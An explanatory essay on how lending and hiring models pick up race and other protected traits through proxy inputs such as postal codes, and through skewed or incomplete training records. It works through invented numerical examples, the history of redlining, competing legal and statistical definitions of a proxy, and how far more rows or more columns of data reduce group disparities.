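# Proxy variables and skewed training data in lending and hiring models, and how far more complete data can correct them

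## How lending and hiring models use proxies and past records

Lenders use statistical models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and employers use similar models to sort job applications. With narrow exceptions, US law forbids lenders and employers from basing decisions on protected attributes such as race, sex or age, so they usually leave these attributes out of their models. A model can still turn down one group more often than another, because other inputs, such as the applicant's postal code, correlate with group membership, and because the past records engineers use to build the model may be uneven or wrong.

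### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. The inputs to the bank's model are her income, debts, number of credit accounts, missed payments and postal code. To build the model, the bank's engineers collected the same facts about several thousand earlier borrowers and labeled each borrower "repaid" or "defaulted". The label is the recorded outcome that the model is meant to predict.

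Training a model means searching for a formula that links the inputs to the label. In logistic regression, which lenders have used for decades, the formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The training program adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. If past borrowers in a postal code defaulted more often than expected from their incomes, debts and other inputs, that postal code gets a weight that lowers the score, even if nobody at the bank has an opinion about the place.

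The formula gives this woman a score, say an 81% chance of repaying, which the bank compares with a cutoff. If the bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 83%, so it turns her down.

When someone applies for a sales job, a hiring model's inputs come from her résumé, such as her degrees, former job titles and years in each post. The label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, is harder to choose because the employer has to decide what makes a good employee. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines a company that defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If workers with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live farther from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage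 even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. Many employers use a label they already have, such as whether a recruiter hired an earlier applicant. A model trained on that label predicts what the recruiter would have decided, which may differ from how well the applicant would have done the job.

In hiring, the cutoff is often a rank, as when a recruiter reads only the top twenty résumés. Some newer screeners don't use the employer's own records. Instead, a general-purpose language model rates each résumé against the job description, so the past records behind the score are the vast body of text the model was trained on. Many American workers now apply through some kind of AI screener, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) by Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal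 agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

### Two things a postal code can stand in for

A bank assessing a woman's loan application does not know whether she has savings elsewhere or whether the largest employer in her town is about to close. Both affect her ability to repay. Her postal code is correlated with both, so it improves the bank's forecast of whether she will repay. This makes it a proxy for a cause, which is an input that predicts the outcome because it is correlated with an unmeasured factor that affects the outcome. The postal code also allows a reasonably accurate guess at her race, so it is also a proxy for a group, which is an input from which one can infer membership of a protected group.

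The same input can both predict default and act as a proxy for race. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a bank whose model, trained on twenty years of loan records that do not include skin colour, links one postal code to default. If the bank then refuses everyone who lives there, and the postal code correlates with racial origin, it unintentionally harms one racial group. Dropping such an input is not always practical. In *Will big data help end discrimination—or make it worse?* (Noyes, 2015), Solon Barocas, a researcher on data and discrimination, gives the example of real estate, where he says location matters too much to leave out.

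The tutoring company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online service, depending on where the customer lived. ProPublica journalists, cited by Zuiderveen Borgesius, found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to get a higher price, whatever their income. The company probably never considered ethnicity. In hiring, selecting people with degrees from famous, expensive universities can have a similar effect if few members of some racial groups attend those universities.

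Analysts can partly check whether an input is a proxy for a cause. If postal code still predicts default among applicants of a single race, for example, it carries information about something besides race.

### Why American postal codes carry race

A postal code can act as a proxy for race in the United States because Black and white Americans still live largely apart. *Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) measures this separation with the index of dissimilarity, the percentage of either group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix. The index averaged 55 in the 2020 census, down from 77 in 1980. The typical white resident of a metropolitan area lived in a neighbourhood that was 69% white and 9% Black, while the typical Black resident lived in one that was 41% Black and 34% white. The index was about 74 in New York, Chicago and Detroit but averaged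 only 34 in metropolitan areas with few Black residents, so a postal code is a much better proxy for race in some cities than in others. Postal areas are also usually larger than the census tracts used for these figures, so they show the separation somewhat less clearly.

Federal housing policy contributed to this. Between 1935 and 1940 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), an agency created in the Depression to refinance troubled mortgages, drew maps of 239 cities that graded neighbourhoods for lending risk from A to D. The D areas were coloured red, which is the usual explanation for the term "redlining", meaning the refusal of credit to a whole neighbourhood. Race often determined the grade. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder's *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* quotes a file on a district of Tacoma, Washington, that appraisers might have graded one level higher if Black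 and immigrant families had not lived there. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, warned in its manuals against "undesirable racial or nationality groups". By 1949 it insured the mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

Scholars disagree about how much the HOLC maps affected neighbourhoods. Aaronson and colleagues compared neighbours on either side of the map boundaries, using matched boundaries elsewhere to allow for existing differences. They estimated that the maps could account for 15 to 30% of the gap between D and C neighbourhoods in Black population share and in homeownership from 1950 to 1980, and for 40% of the gap in house values. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) traced more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. It found that before the maps existed, the FHA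 already avoided the poor urban neighbourhoods where most Black residents lived, and that it changed little afterwards. It also found that HOLC lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers, and made 90% of its loans before its mapping began.

In Penn LDI's *One Agency's Maps Are Known for Documenting Redlining*, Amy Hillier, who has studied the maps for more than two decades, calls them "merely a proxy" for racist practices across government and private lending. Aaronson and colleagues concede that probably nobody will ever know how far lenders used the maps. The dispute is only about this set of documents. Both sides accept that the FHA practised redlining, and which agency's map came first makes no difference to a model trained on today's addresses.

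### How past records go wrong

A postal code can be a proxy for race even in a dataset with no errors. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued by the Justice Department and other federal agencies, accordingly mentions correlation with protected groups separately from faults in the data, which it lists as unrepresentative or imbalanced datasets, historical bias and other errors.

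*Underrepresentation* means that a group's share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the model will judge. For example, a bank that has lent for years through suburban branches might launch a phone app and find that people under 25 make up 3% of its past borrowers but 30% of its new applicants. A model trained on the past borrowers will mostly reflect the older ones, because errors on 3% of the rows hardly affect the overall fit. Burrows argues that hiring tools have this problem and shut out qualified workers as a result.

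If a supervisor rates women's sales work below equal work by men, the records will make women look like worse hires. This is *label bias*, systematic error in the recorded outcomes of one group. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an early case in which a British medical school built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, basing it on the school's own past admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. He adds that the people such a program replaces may be no fairer, so it matters whether one compares the program with them or with an ideal selector.

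Lending and hiring records are missing some outcomes, a problem statisticians call *selective labels*. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lent to them, and an employer learns how people work only if it hired them. If a bank has refused nearly everyone with less than a year in their job, it has almost no evidence on whether such people repay. The few it accepted, perhaps because a relative guaranteed the loan, are a poor guide to the rest.

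Some applicants have a *thin file*, a credit record with few accounts or few years of history. A 23-year-old who has always paid the rent and phone bill on time may have one, because those payments often never reach the credit bureaus. Records can also be noisy, as when a bureau mixes up two people with the same name or software misreads the dates on a résumé. In either case, the lender cannot tell a careful payer from a careless one and gives both similar, middling scores. If it refuses applicants with thin files, those files stay thin because there is no new loan to add to them.

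### Four measures on 24 invented applicants

The table below shows 24 loan applicants, 12 each from groups X and Y. The lender knows only whether each applicant lives in the North or the South postal area. It estimates that everyone in the North has a 75% chance of repaying and everyone in the South has a 25% chance. It accepts applicants whose estimated chance is above 50%, which is the break-even point if the lender loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Real borrowers default far less often, but these rates keep the arithmetic simple.

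| Group | Postal area | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | North | 75% | 8 | 6 | accept |
| X | South | 25% | 4 | 1 | refuse |
| Y | North | 75% | 4 | 3 | accept |
| Y | South | 25% | 8 | 2 | refuse |

A real lender could not fill in the "would repay" column for the people it refused, because of selective labels.

The *adverse impact ratio* is a group's acceptance rate divided by the highest acceptance rate of any group. The lender accepts 8 of 12 applicants from X and 4 of 12 from Y, so the ratio for Y is 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

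The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference between two groups in the share of truly qualified people who are accepted. For a lender, these are the applicants who would repay, so the measure leaves out those who would have defaulted. Seven applicants from X would repay, and the lender accepts six of them, or 86%. Five from Y would repay, and it accepts three, or 60%, so the gap is 26 percentage points.

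*Calibration* means that, at every score, the share of people who repay matches the score, so three quarters of those with a score of 75% repay. This lender's scores are calibrated within each group. In the North, 6 of 8 applicants from X and 3 of 4 from Y would repay; in the South, 1 of 4 from X and 2 of 8 from Y would. A loan officer can therefore read a score of 75% the same way for either group.

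*AUC* ("area under the curve") is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the positive cases are the people who would repay. Twelve repayers and twelve defaulters make 144 pairs. The repayer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the same score in 54 and the lower score in 9, so the AUC is (81 + 27) / 144 = 0.75. Within each group alone, the AUC is 0.73.

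The lender treats X and Y alike by calibration and AUC, but quite differently by the other two measures. A well-known dispute over fairness measures involved COMPAS, a score used in parts of the US to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher-risk. The score's maker denied that this made it unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that the two sides were mainly using different standards of fairness, which statisticians have shown can conflict. When the true rates differ between groups, as here (7 in 12 would repay in X, 5 in 12 in Y), a calibrated score cannot also have equal rates of both kinds of error across the groups unless it predicts perfectly.

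In US law, *disparate treatment* means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute or a deliberate substitute for it. A bank engages in disparate treatment if it rejects applicants from a postal code because most residents there are Black, even if its forms never mention race.

*Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Claimants rely on data about outcomes and need not prove intent, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. But a federal rule in force since July 2026 bars such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

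### What a fuller dataset would have to add

The records of the 24 applicants have none of the faults described above. The groups are of equal size, and the records give the true outcome for every applicant, including those refused. The lender still accepts half as many people from Y as from X because it lacks any fact, such as savings, that separates payers from defaulters inside each postal area. If it could tell them apart perfectly, it would accept seven applicants from X and five from Y. The equal opportunity gap would disappear, and the adverse impact ratio would rise to 0.71, which is still below four-fifths.

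A dataset becomes more complete when it includes more people, more facts about each person, or the outcomes of applicants who were previously rejected. Which of the faults would each addition correct, and which would remain after all three?

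## Why removing race or sex from a model leaves its proxies

The example of the 24 applicants did not include a reason why people in one postal area default more than people in another. A second example adds a reason and shows what happens to a proxy when the lender learns it.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans, half from group A and half from group B. The lender knows whether each applicant lives in the North or the South, but not which group they belong to. In group A, 80% live in the North, while 80% of group B live in the South. Default depends only on savings, and 20% of people with low savings default, compared with 5% of those with high savings. In group B, 60% have low savings, compared with 20% in group A. Within each group, savings don't vary by area.

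| Group | Area | Applicants | Low savings | High savings | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 800 | 160 | 640 | 64 |
| A | South | 200 | 40 | 160 | 16 |
| B | North | 200 | 120 | 80 | 28 |
| B | South | 800 | 480 | 320 | 112 |

If the lender's model uses only area, it gives everyone in the North a default risk of 9.2%, because 92 of the 1,000 people there default, and everyone in the South a risk of 12.8%. The lender refuses anyone with a risk above 10%, so it refuses everyone in the South, including 80% of B and 20% of A.

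Now suppose the lender also asks about savings. A model with both inputs scores people with low savings at 20% and people with high savings at 5%, wherever they live, so the area no longer has any weight as a proxy. The lender refuses everyone with low savings, which is 60% of B and 20% of A. The gap between the refusal rates narrows from 60 percentage points to 40 but does not close, because B has less saved. The equal opportunity gap falls from 60 points to 38.

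The lender also gains. It used to make 1,000 loans and lose 92 of them, and it now makes 1,200 and loses 60. Among members of B, 320 people in the South with good savings now get loans they would have been refused, while 120 people in the North with low savings are now refused loans they would have received. The refusal rate for A stays at 20%, but 160 of the 200 people refused are different from before.

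A lender that knew each applicant's group but not their savings would score A at 8% and B at 14%, and would refuse all of B and none of A. Hiding the group spared the one fifth of B living in the North from refusal.

### The arithmetic of a missing variable

The area-only model forecasts correctly, in the sense that 12.8% of people in the South do default. Its weight on the area is wrong only as a measure of what living in the South does to a person's risk, which is nothing. Statisticians call this distortion omitted-variable bias. Suppose the true relationship is

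default risk = a + b × W + c × Z

where W is an input the lender has and Z is one it lacks. If the lender fits a linear model without Z, the weight on W comes out as

b + c × d

where d is the average difference in Z between people who differ by one unit in W. The extra term, c × d, is large when the missing variable matters a lot for default and also goes closely with the input the lender kept.

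In the example, let W be 1 for the South and 0 for the North, and let Z be 1 for low savings. The area has no effect of its own, so b is 0. Low savings add 15 percentage points of risk, so c is 0.15. Savings are low for 52% of people in the South and 28% in the North, so d is 0.24. The product of c and d is 0.036, or 3.6 points, which is the difference between 12.8% and 9.2%.

The same calculation works with group membership as the missing variable. Members of B default 6 points more often than members of A, and B makes up 80% of the South but 20% of the North. Multiplying the default gap by the difference in B's share gives 0.06 × 0.6, or 3.6 points again. Both calculations are right because area predicts default through group membership, which in turn predicts default through savings.

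Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, studied the case in which the missing variable is the protected attribute. A simple check for this case is to add the protected attribute back into the model and see whether the weight on the suspect input changes, which *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes as a coefficient shift. Here the weight on the area drops from 3.6 points to zero. According to the same paper, a 2023 draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator applies this idea without naming the statistics behind it.

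*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives a starker case. A bank may not refuse people because they are divorced, but its model predicts default from a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. Together, these explain all the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the two proxies lose all their predictive power, because they predicted default only by indicating who was divorced.

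The check doesn't show why group membership predicts default, which a lender needs to know to decide what to ask applicants. The weight on the area falls to zero when group membership is added to the data, but it also falls to zero when savings are added. The check can also lead an auditor to underestimate the proxying. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) mentions algorithms that spread weight over every input correlated with the outcome. A model trained this way could keep some weight on the area even with group membership in the data.

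### Redundant encodings

Deleting the postal area as well would remove the proxy in the example, but it would leave the lender with no information, so everyone would get the overall average risk of 11%. Real lenders have many more inputs, and in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) Barocas and Selbst argued that these tend to contain the same information several times over. They used the computer scientists' term "redundant encodings" for cases in which membership of a protected class "happens to be encoded in other data" (quoted in Zuiderveen Borgesius).

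Combining proxies quickly makes group membership easier to predict. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's phone brand and old school, and that each of these, like living in the South, has a value shared by 80% of B and 20% of A. An applicant with any one of the three values is four times as likely to belong to B as to A. If the three are otherwise unrelated, the odds that an applicant with all of them belongs to B are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the lender deletes the postal area, the odds are still 16 to 1, or 94%. Real inputs overlap, so each new one adds less than this, but real lenders have far more than three.

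An input that encodes race may also be a good reason for a decision. Barocas and Selbst therefore concluded that the only way to ensure decisions don't systematically disadvantage protected groups is to make all decisions less accurate.

The savings example only partly supports this. Adding savings made the lender's decisions more accurate and also narrowed the gap, so a lender that knows little about its applicants doesn't yet face the trade-off. Once savings are in the model, the lender does face it, because closing the remaining 40 points would mean accepting members of B with a 20% risk of default or rejecting members of A with a 5% risk, and either choice costs it money.

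### When more direct data ends the proxying

Barocas and Selbst also suggested that some persistent discrimination "may be the result of a lack of information". Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, quote that remark and work out when more information would help. They count a neutral practice as proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of that harm. The firm need not intend the discrimination or know about it.

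Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are genetic variants that raise the risk of some cancers. People who join are more likely to have the cancers in their family, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. The higher price also falls mainly on Black customers. Yet Prince and Schwarcz would probably not call it proxy discrimination by race, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included race. (They assume that income, access to healthcare and the like account for any racial difference in life expectancy.)

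Whether better data can stop a model from using proxies depends on why the protected trait predicts the outcome. Suppose a job really requires tall people, and applicants don't state their height. Sex predicts height, but the employer may not use it, so the model uses something that predicts sex, such as what people watch on Netflix. Once the employer records height, viewing habits no longer improve the model's predictions. Prince and Schwarcz call this indirect proxy discrimination, and the savings example is another case of it.

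Sometimes nobody can yet measure the trait that directly affects the outcome. Young women drive more carefully than young men on average, but insurers have had few ways to observe care directly. If insurers can't use sex, their models will use proxies for it. Prince and Schwarcz call such cases opaque and think they may disappear as measurement improves. For instance, devices that record sudden braking already give insurers a more direct measure of careful driving.

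More data cannot solve the proxy problem when the trait itself causes the outcome. People with the gene for Huntington's disease will almost certainly develop it, and nothing unrelated to the gene helps to predict it. An insurer barred from using the genetic test will still find family history or visits to a support group's website informative. Buying more data makes the problem worse because it gives the insurer more ways to guess the test result.

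Real cases mix all three kinds of proxying. Women live longer than men partly because of differences in smoking, which an insurer can ask about, partly because of social roles that are hard to quantify, and partly because of biology. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that it is extremely difficult in practice to tell which kind a given model uses.

If race predicts default, that is because of things like savings, family wealth and job security, not because race causes default in the way that the Huntington's gene causes the disease. Better data could therefore in principle end the proxying, but in practice lenders can measure only some of these things. A bank can ask to see a savings account, but it has no record of whether an applicant's parents would cover a missed payment. Hiring can be harder. Prince and Schwarcz point out that disability or age may directly predict something an employer legitimately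 wants, such as more hours worked.

Withholding a relevant fact can also create a proxy. Several US states have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on a first application. Prince and Schwarcz cite economists who warn that an employer determined to avoid people with records may then use race as a proxy instead. But Prince and Schwarcz consider more data a risky remedy, because a model that has been using race to predict past imprisonment might use the new data either to predict it without race or to identify race more precisely. Applicants also lose some privacy when more data are collected.

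Training gives weight to whatever reduces the error, and a proxy for a predictive trait reduces it. Prince and Schwarcz describe this as models seeking out substitutes, and they call proxying by AI "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids a trait whose predictive power nothing else captures more directly. How closely the proxies can replace the trait depends on how well the inputs encode it. In the savings example, members of B default 6 points more often than members of A, but the two groups' average scores in the area-only model differ by only about 2 points, because one postal area is a crude guide to the group. Adding the phone brand and the school would bring that difference closer to the full 6.

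### Training with the attribute, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor proposed a correction for cases where omitting group membership distorts a model's other weights. The lender first fits the model with group membership included, so that the other inputs keep only the predictive power they have within groups. When it scores applicants, it then enters the same value for everyone, the population average. Deleting the term instead would not work, because the rest of the formula was fitted with it included. In the savings example, deletion would score everyone as a member of A, at 8%.

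For the lender that knows only the area, the formula fitted with group membership included is 8%, plus 6 points for members of B, plus nothing for the South. Half the applicants belong to B, so the lender enters one half as everyone's group membership, and everyone scores 11%. This correction removes the proxy completely, but the lender can no longer tell applicants apart, and it now refuses them all because its cutoff is 10%.

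The method looks better when the area itself also affects the risk of default. Suppose a factory in the South is closing, which adds one percentage point to the risk of everyone who lives there. The uncorrected scores are 9.2% in the North and 13.8% in the South, a difference of 4.6 points, 3.6 of which come from the area acting as a proxy. The corrected scores are 11% and 12%. A lender that banned postal areas altogether would lose the factory's one-point effect as well as the proxy effect. Pope and Sydnor's method keeps the factory's effect, which is why they wrote that it preserves more predictive accuracy than a ban on contentious inputs. It still predicts less well than the uncorrected model, because the 3.6 points helped to forecast who would default.

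The correction does not remove differences between groups that come from an input that is predictive within each group. If the lender also has savings data, the fitted formula becomes 5%, plus 15 points for low savings, with nothing for area or group. With no group term to average out, the lender still refuses 60% of B and 20% of A. The method does not address why B has less saved.

Prince and Schwarcz think the approach is promising but list several practical problems. The mathematics is harder for models other than ordinary linear regression, and regulators might lack the expertise to check that a firm had done it properly. The firm has to collect the protected attribute and measure how well it predicts, and might be tempted to use the attribute if it predicts very well. Courts might also object to a procedure that handles race explicitly, even to neutralise it. Prince and Schwarcz also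 cite a warning from Altenburger and Ho, who tried the technique on food safety inspections and think it may be unsuitable when a disparity comes from bias.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, raises a more basic objection to this correction, which assumes that race can be separated from its proxies. American officials have long used those same proxies to decide people's race. Nineteenth-century courts judged race by hair texture and nose shape. Census enumerators were told to record people of mixed Native American and white descent as white or Indian depending on which community they lived among. The article argues that if where people lived helped determine whether they were officially Indian, it makes little sense to remove race from an address and call what remains race-neutral.

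This objection is about what the result means, and the article says that it does not question the method's empirical rigor. A lender can truthfully claim that the regression removes whatever the postal code shares with the race people put on a form, but not that what remains of the postal code has nothing to do with race, especially in cities where federal housing agencies considered race when deciding which neighbourhoods were a good risk.

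### What counts as a proxy

So far, this section has used "proxy" to mean whatever each calculation required, but people disagree about what the word means. Tschantz compares two sentences: "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first describes a correlation that would exist even if no lender had a model, while the second describes what a particular model does. The table applies five common criteria for a proxy to a postal code and a credit score.

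| An input is a proxy for a group if... | Postal code | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates with group membership | yes, strongly in segregated cities | yes |
| one can reconstruct group membership from it | in the most segregated areas | poorly, on its own |
| it predicts the outcome only through group membership | no, if local jobs or prices also matter | unlikely for loans |
| it correlates with the group and changing it changes the decision | yes, if the model gives it weight | yes, in most credit models |
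| the model would be as accurate without it | depends on the other inputs | seldom |

Correlation is the simplest criterion for a proxy, and it classes the most inputs as proxies. Fagan cites average credit scores of 734 for white Americans, 701 for Hispanic Americans and 677 for Black Americans. By this criterion, the score is a proxy for race, and so is almost anything else a lender might record. The result also depends on the population examined. Tschantz imagines an input that has no correlation with race across the world, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. He warns that an auditor free to choose the population could go "proxy fishing" and accuse a great many inputs of being proxies.

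Reconstructability is a stricter criterion for a proxy. Weerts and colleagues (2024) define an input's "proxy capacity" as the extent to which one can recreate the protected attribute from it. They distinguish simple proxies, which are single inputs, from complex proxies, which are combinations of inputs that reveal the group only together. Many people of every race have a credit score of 680, so the score alone has little proxy capacity, but it could still be part of a complex proxy.

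According to Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, the criterion that a proxy predicts only through group membership comes from the US Federal Reserve. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace and paid for the research. Because of the word "only", an input with any independent predictive power doesn't qualify. In the original savings example, the area is a proxy, but it stops being one when the factory closure gives it one point of independent predictive power, even though 3.6 of its 4.6 points still come from the group. Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part" definition would still count it as a proxy. Sharma objects that the Federal Reserve's definition depends on the outcome being predicted, so the same input can be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of fraud. That seems less of a defect than Sharma suggests, since the harm also depends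 on the model. A more serious practical difficulty is that the test needs reliable records of outcomes.

It can be hard to tell whether credit information predicts risk in its own right or as a proxy. Car and home insurers use it to set prices, and critics say it stands in for race and income. The insurers reply that people who are careful with money are also careful with cars. Prince and Schwarcz find the critics' charge plausible but think much of the evidence favours the insurers. They cite a study co-written by Schwarcz, which found that one insurer's scores did not act as a proxy for income. In lending, the link between credit scores and risk is more direct, because a score summarises how someone has repaid earlier debts. Even if a score predicts repayment partly by standing in for race, that is unlikely to be the only reason it does.

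*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) instead defines proxy discrimination by whether a system uses the proxy. You can check this by reading the code or by experiment, for example by changing only the postal code on an application and seeing whether the score moves. The paper argues that comparing outcomes between groups doesn't reveal what caused the difference, and that both legal claims and repairs depend on the cause. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson extended the idea to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. But finding that a model uses a proxy proves little by itself. Savings also correlate with the group and move the score, so somebody still has to decide whether the use is justified.

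Fagan would settle that by comparing models. A lender should drop any input it can remove without losing accuracy, and if two models predict equally well, it should use the one with less "total proxy power". A lender that relies heavily on postal codes might then have to switch to credit scores, provided the costs were similar. This rule fits the savings example, because a lender that knows about savings can drop the area without losing accuracy.

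Fagan's suggested way to measure proxy power is less convincing. In some cases, he says, one can add race to a finished model and see how much more of the variation in repayment the model then explains. If the figure rises from 65% to 70%, the model's proxy power is 5%. But this calculation measures the part of race that the proxies have missed. An input that matched race perfectly would score zero, because race would have nothing left to add. The surname and joint-account inputs in Fagan's divorce example would also score zero, because they explained everything before marital status was added.

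Courts have not settled what counts as a proxy either. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes how the US Supreme Court, in *Rice v. Cayetano*, treated Hawaiian ancestry as a proxy for race even though the two did not fully coincide. A federal appeals court decided that an employer who withdrew a Black woman's job offer because she would not cut off her locks had not used hairstyle as a proxy for race, reasoning that a hairstyle, unlike hair texture, can be changed. People can change their address too, so by that reasoning even the postal code would not qualify. The article concludes that no formal property makes something a racial proxy, and that deciding what counts as one is always a moral and political choice. It is right that how much correlation with race a society should tolerate in a useful input is such a choice, but which fact a lender should collect next is an empirical question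 that the coefficient shift and the omitted-variable formula help to answer.

### A threshold for proxy capacity

Compliance staff at lenders have to make such decisions for hundreds of inputs, and many sort them into green, yellow and red lists using both statistics and judgement. Sharma proposed a uniform test that divides an input's values into regions, such as individual postal codes or ten income bands, and calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the protected group. If the highest share reaches a threshold T, the input is a proxy.

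Sharma uses the highest share because an average can hide a value that reveals group membership. In one simulation with 10,000 records, 20% of people belonged to the group, but they were concentrated in one part of an input's range. In the strongest version, members made up 91% of the most revealing tenth of the records. Yet the ordinary correlation between the input and the group was only 0.02, and the AUC for telling members from non-members was 0.52, hardly better than chance.

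A single fixed threshold would treat small groups differently from large ones. Suppose T were always 95%. For a group that makes up half the population, a region reaches 95% if its values are 19 times as common among members as among non-members. For a group that makes up 3%, they would have to be about 614 times as common, so hardly any input would ever count as a proxy for that group. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence, B, which statisticians call a Bayes factor, and lets the threshold vary with the group's share of the population, π:

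T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group are B times the odds for the whole population. With B = 19, T is 0.95 for a group that is half the population and about 0.37 for one that is 3%.

For a group that makes up 13% of applicants, the threshold is 74%. A single postal code in which three quarters of the applicants belonged to the group would mark postal codes as a proxy, however mixed the others were. This standard is strict in a segregated city but lax in the savings example, where group B makes up 80% of the South. Because 80% is below the 95% threshold in that example, area does not count as a proxy, even though the lender uses it to refuse 80% of group B. With the parameter B set at 3, the threshold would be 75% and area would count as a proxy.

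The result therefore depends heavily on B, a number that the lender chooses. Sharma uses 19 as an illustration and suggests that lenders choose B by reference to inputs already accepted as legitimate, such as credit scores. This is consistent, but it also builds existing industry practice into the standard. A higher B suits a lender because it flags fewer inputs. Upstart also has patent applications pending on the methods, which include a way to adjust a flagged input instead of deleting it.

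Sharma acknowledges that the test fails when the input being tested was also used to estimate race. This is a problem for postal codes, because lenders seldom know applicants' race and often estimate it partly from their address.

The test also examines inputs one at a time. The South, the phone brand and the old school each indicate membership in group B with 80% probability, so all three pass when the test's threshold, also called B, is set at 19. Together they indicate membership with 98% probability. Sharma leaves such combinations to a separate check for disparate impact.

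## Which faults in training data shrink as the dataset grows

A lender can make its records more complete by adding rows (more people) or columns (more facts about each person). In the savings example, adding a column for applicants' savings narrowed the gap between the two groups' refusal rates from 60 percentage points to 40. More rows would not have narrowed it. A lender that knows only the postal area, but has records on two million borrowers instead of 2,000, can say very precisely that 12.8% of people in the South default, but it still refuses them all.

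### Variance, bias and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's average error in each group into three parts:

error = variance + bias + noise

If a lender trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, the models would differ because their samples did. *Variance* is the error that comes from these differences. *Bias* is the error that comes from the type of model, for example when a lender fits a straight line to a curved relationship. (Bias in this sense is unrelated to prejudice or label bias.) *Noise* is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available columns. The gap between two groups' error rates is the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise.

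More rows reduce variance, the part of a model's error that underrepresentation makes worse. Suppose a lender's records include only 20 high savers from some small group, and their true risk of default is 5%. There is about an 8% chance that three or more of the 20 defaulted. The lender would then estimate the risk for these savers at 15% or higher and refuse all of them. With 2,000 such borrowers, the estimate would almost always fall between 3.5% and 6.5%.

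Bias depends mainly on the choice of model. If the chance of repaying rises steadily with income in one group but levels off in another, a straight line can fit the first group well and the second badly, however many people the lender adds to the data. More data helps indirectly, because it lets the lender safely use a more flexible model.

Only adding more columns reduces noise. In the savings example, the average squared error of the best possible forecast is about 0.098 if the lender knows only the area and 0.093 if it also knows savings. The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty about who defaults remains, but it changed the decision for hundreds of applicants. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap in error rates unless someone adds information or makes the predictions worse than they need to be. They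 pointed out that most fairness methods make the predictions worse.

They tested these ideas on US census records of 32,561 people, training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year without telling it anyone's sex. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap between these miss rates by 40%. To estimate what still more data would do, they fitted a curve to the errors:

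error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of rows, and α, β and δ are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so δ is the error that would remain with unlimited rows. On this estimate, a gap of about 4 points would remain in the miss rates and about 8 points in the false-positive rates, the share of lower earners whom the model wrongly predicts to be high earners. The false-positive gap was already about 8 points on the full dataset, so more rows would hardly have changed it. These figures are extrapolations, and Chen and colleagues warn that δ is often hard to estimate from a sample of practical size.

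They also looked for cases where another column might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men, while in other occupations it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the men. They suggested finer job categories might help, since "manager" covers jobs with very different salaries, but did not test this.

A small group can get better predictions than a large one. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate of the five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. In a third experiment, on book reviews, the predictions were worse for female authors, and the results suggested that collecting more reviews of their books could remove the difference entirely. A lender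 therefore needs to find out which part of the error differs between groups before paying for more data.

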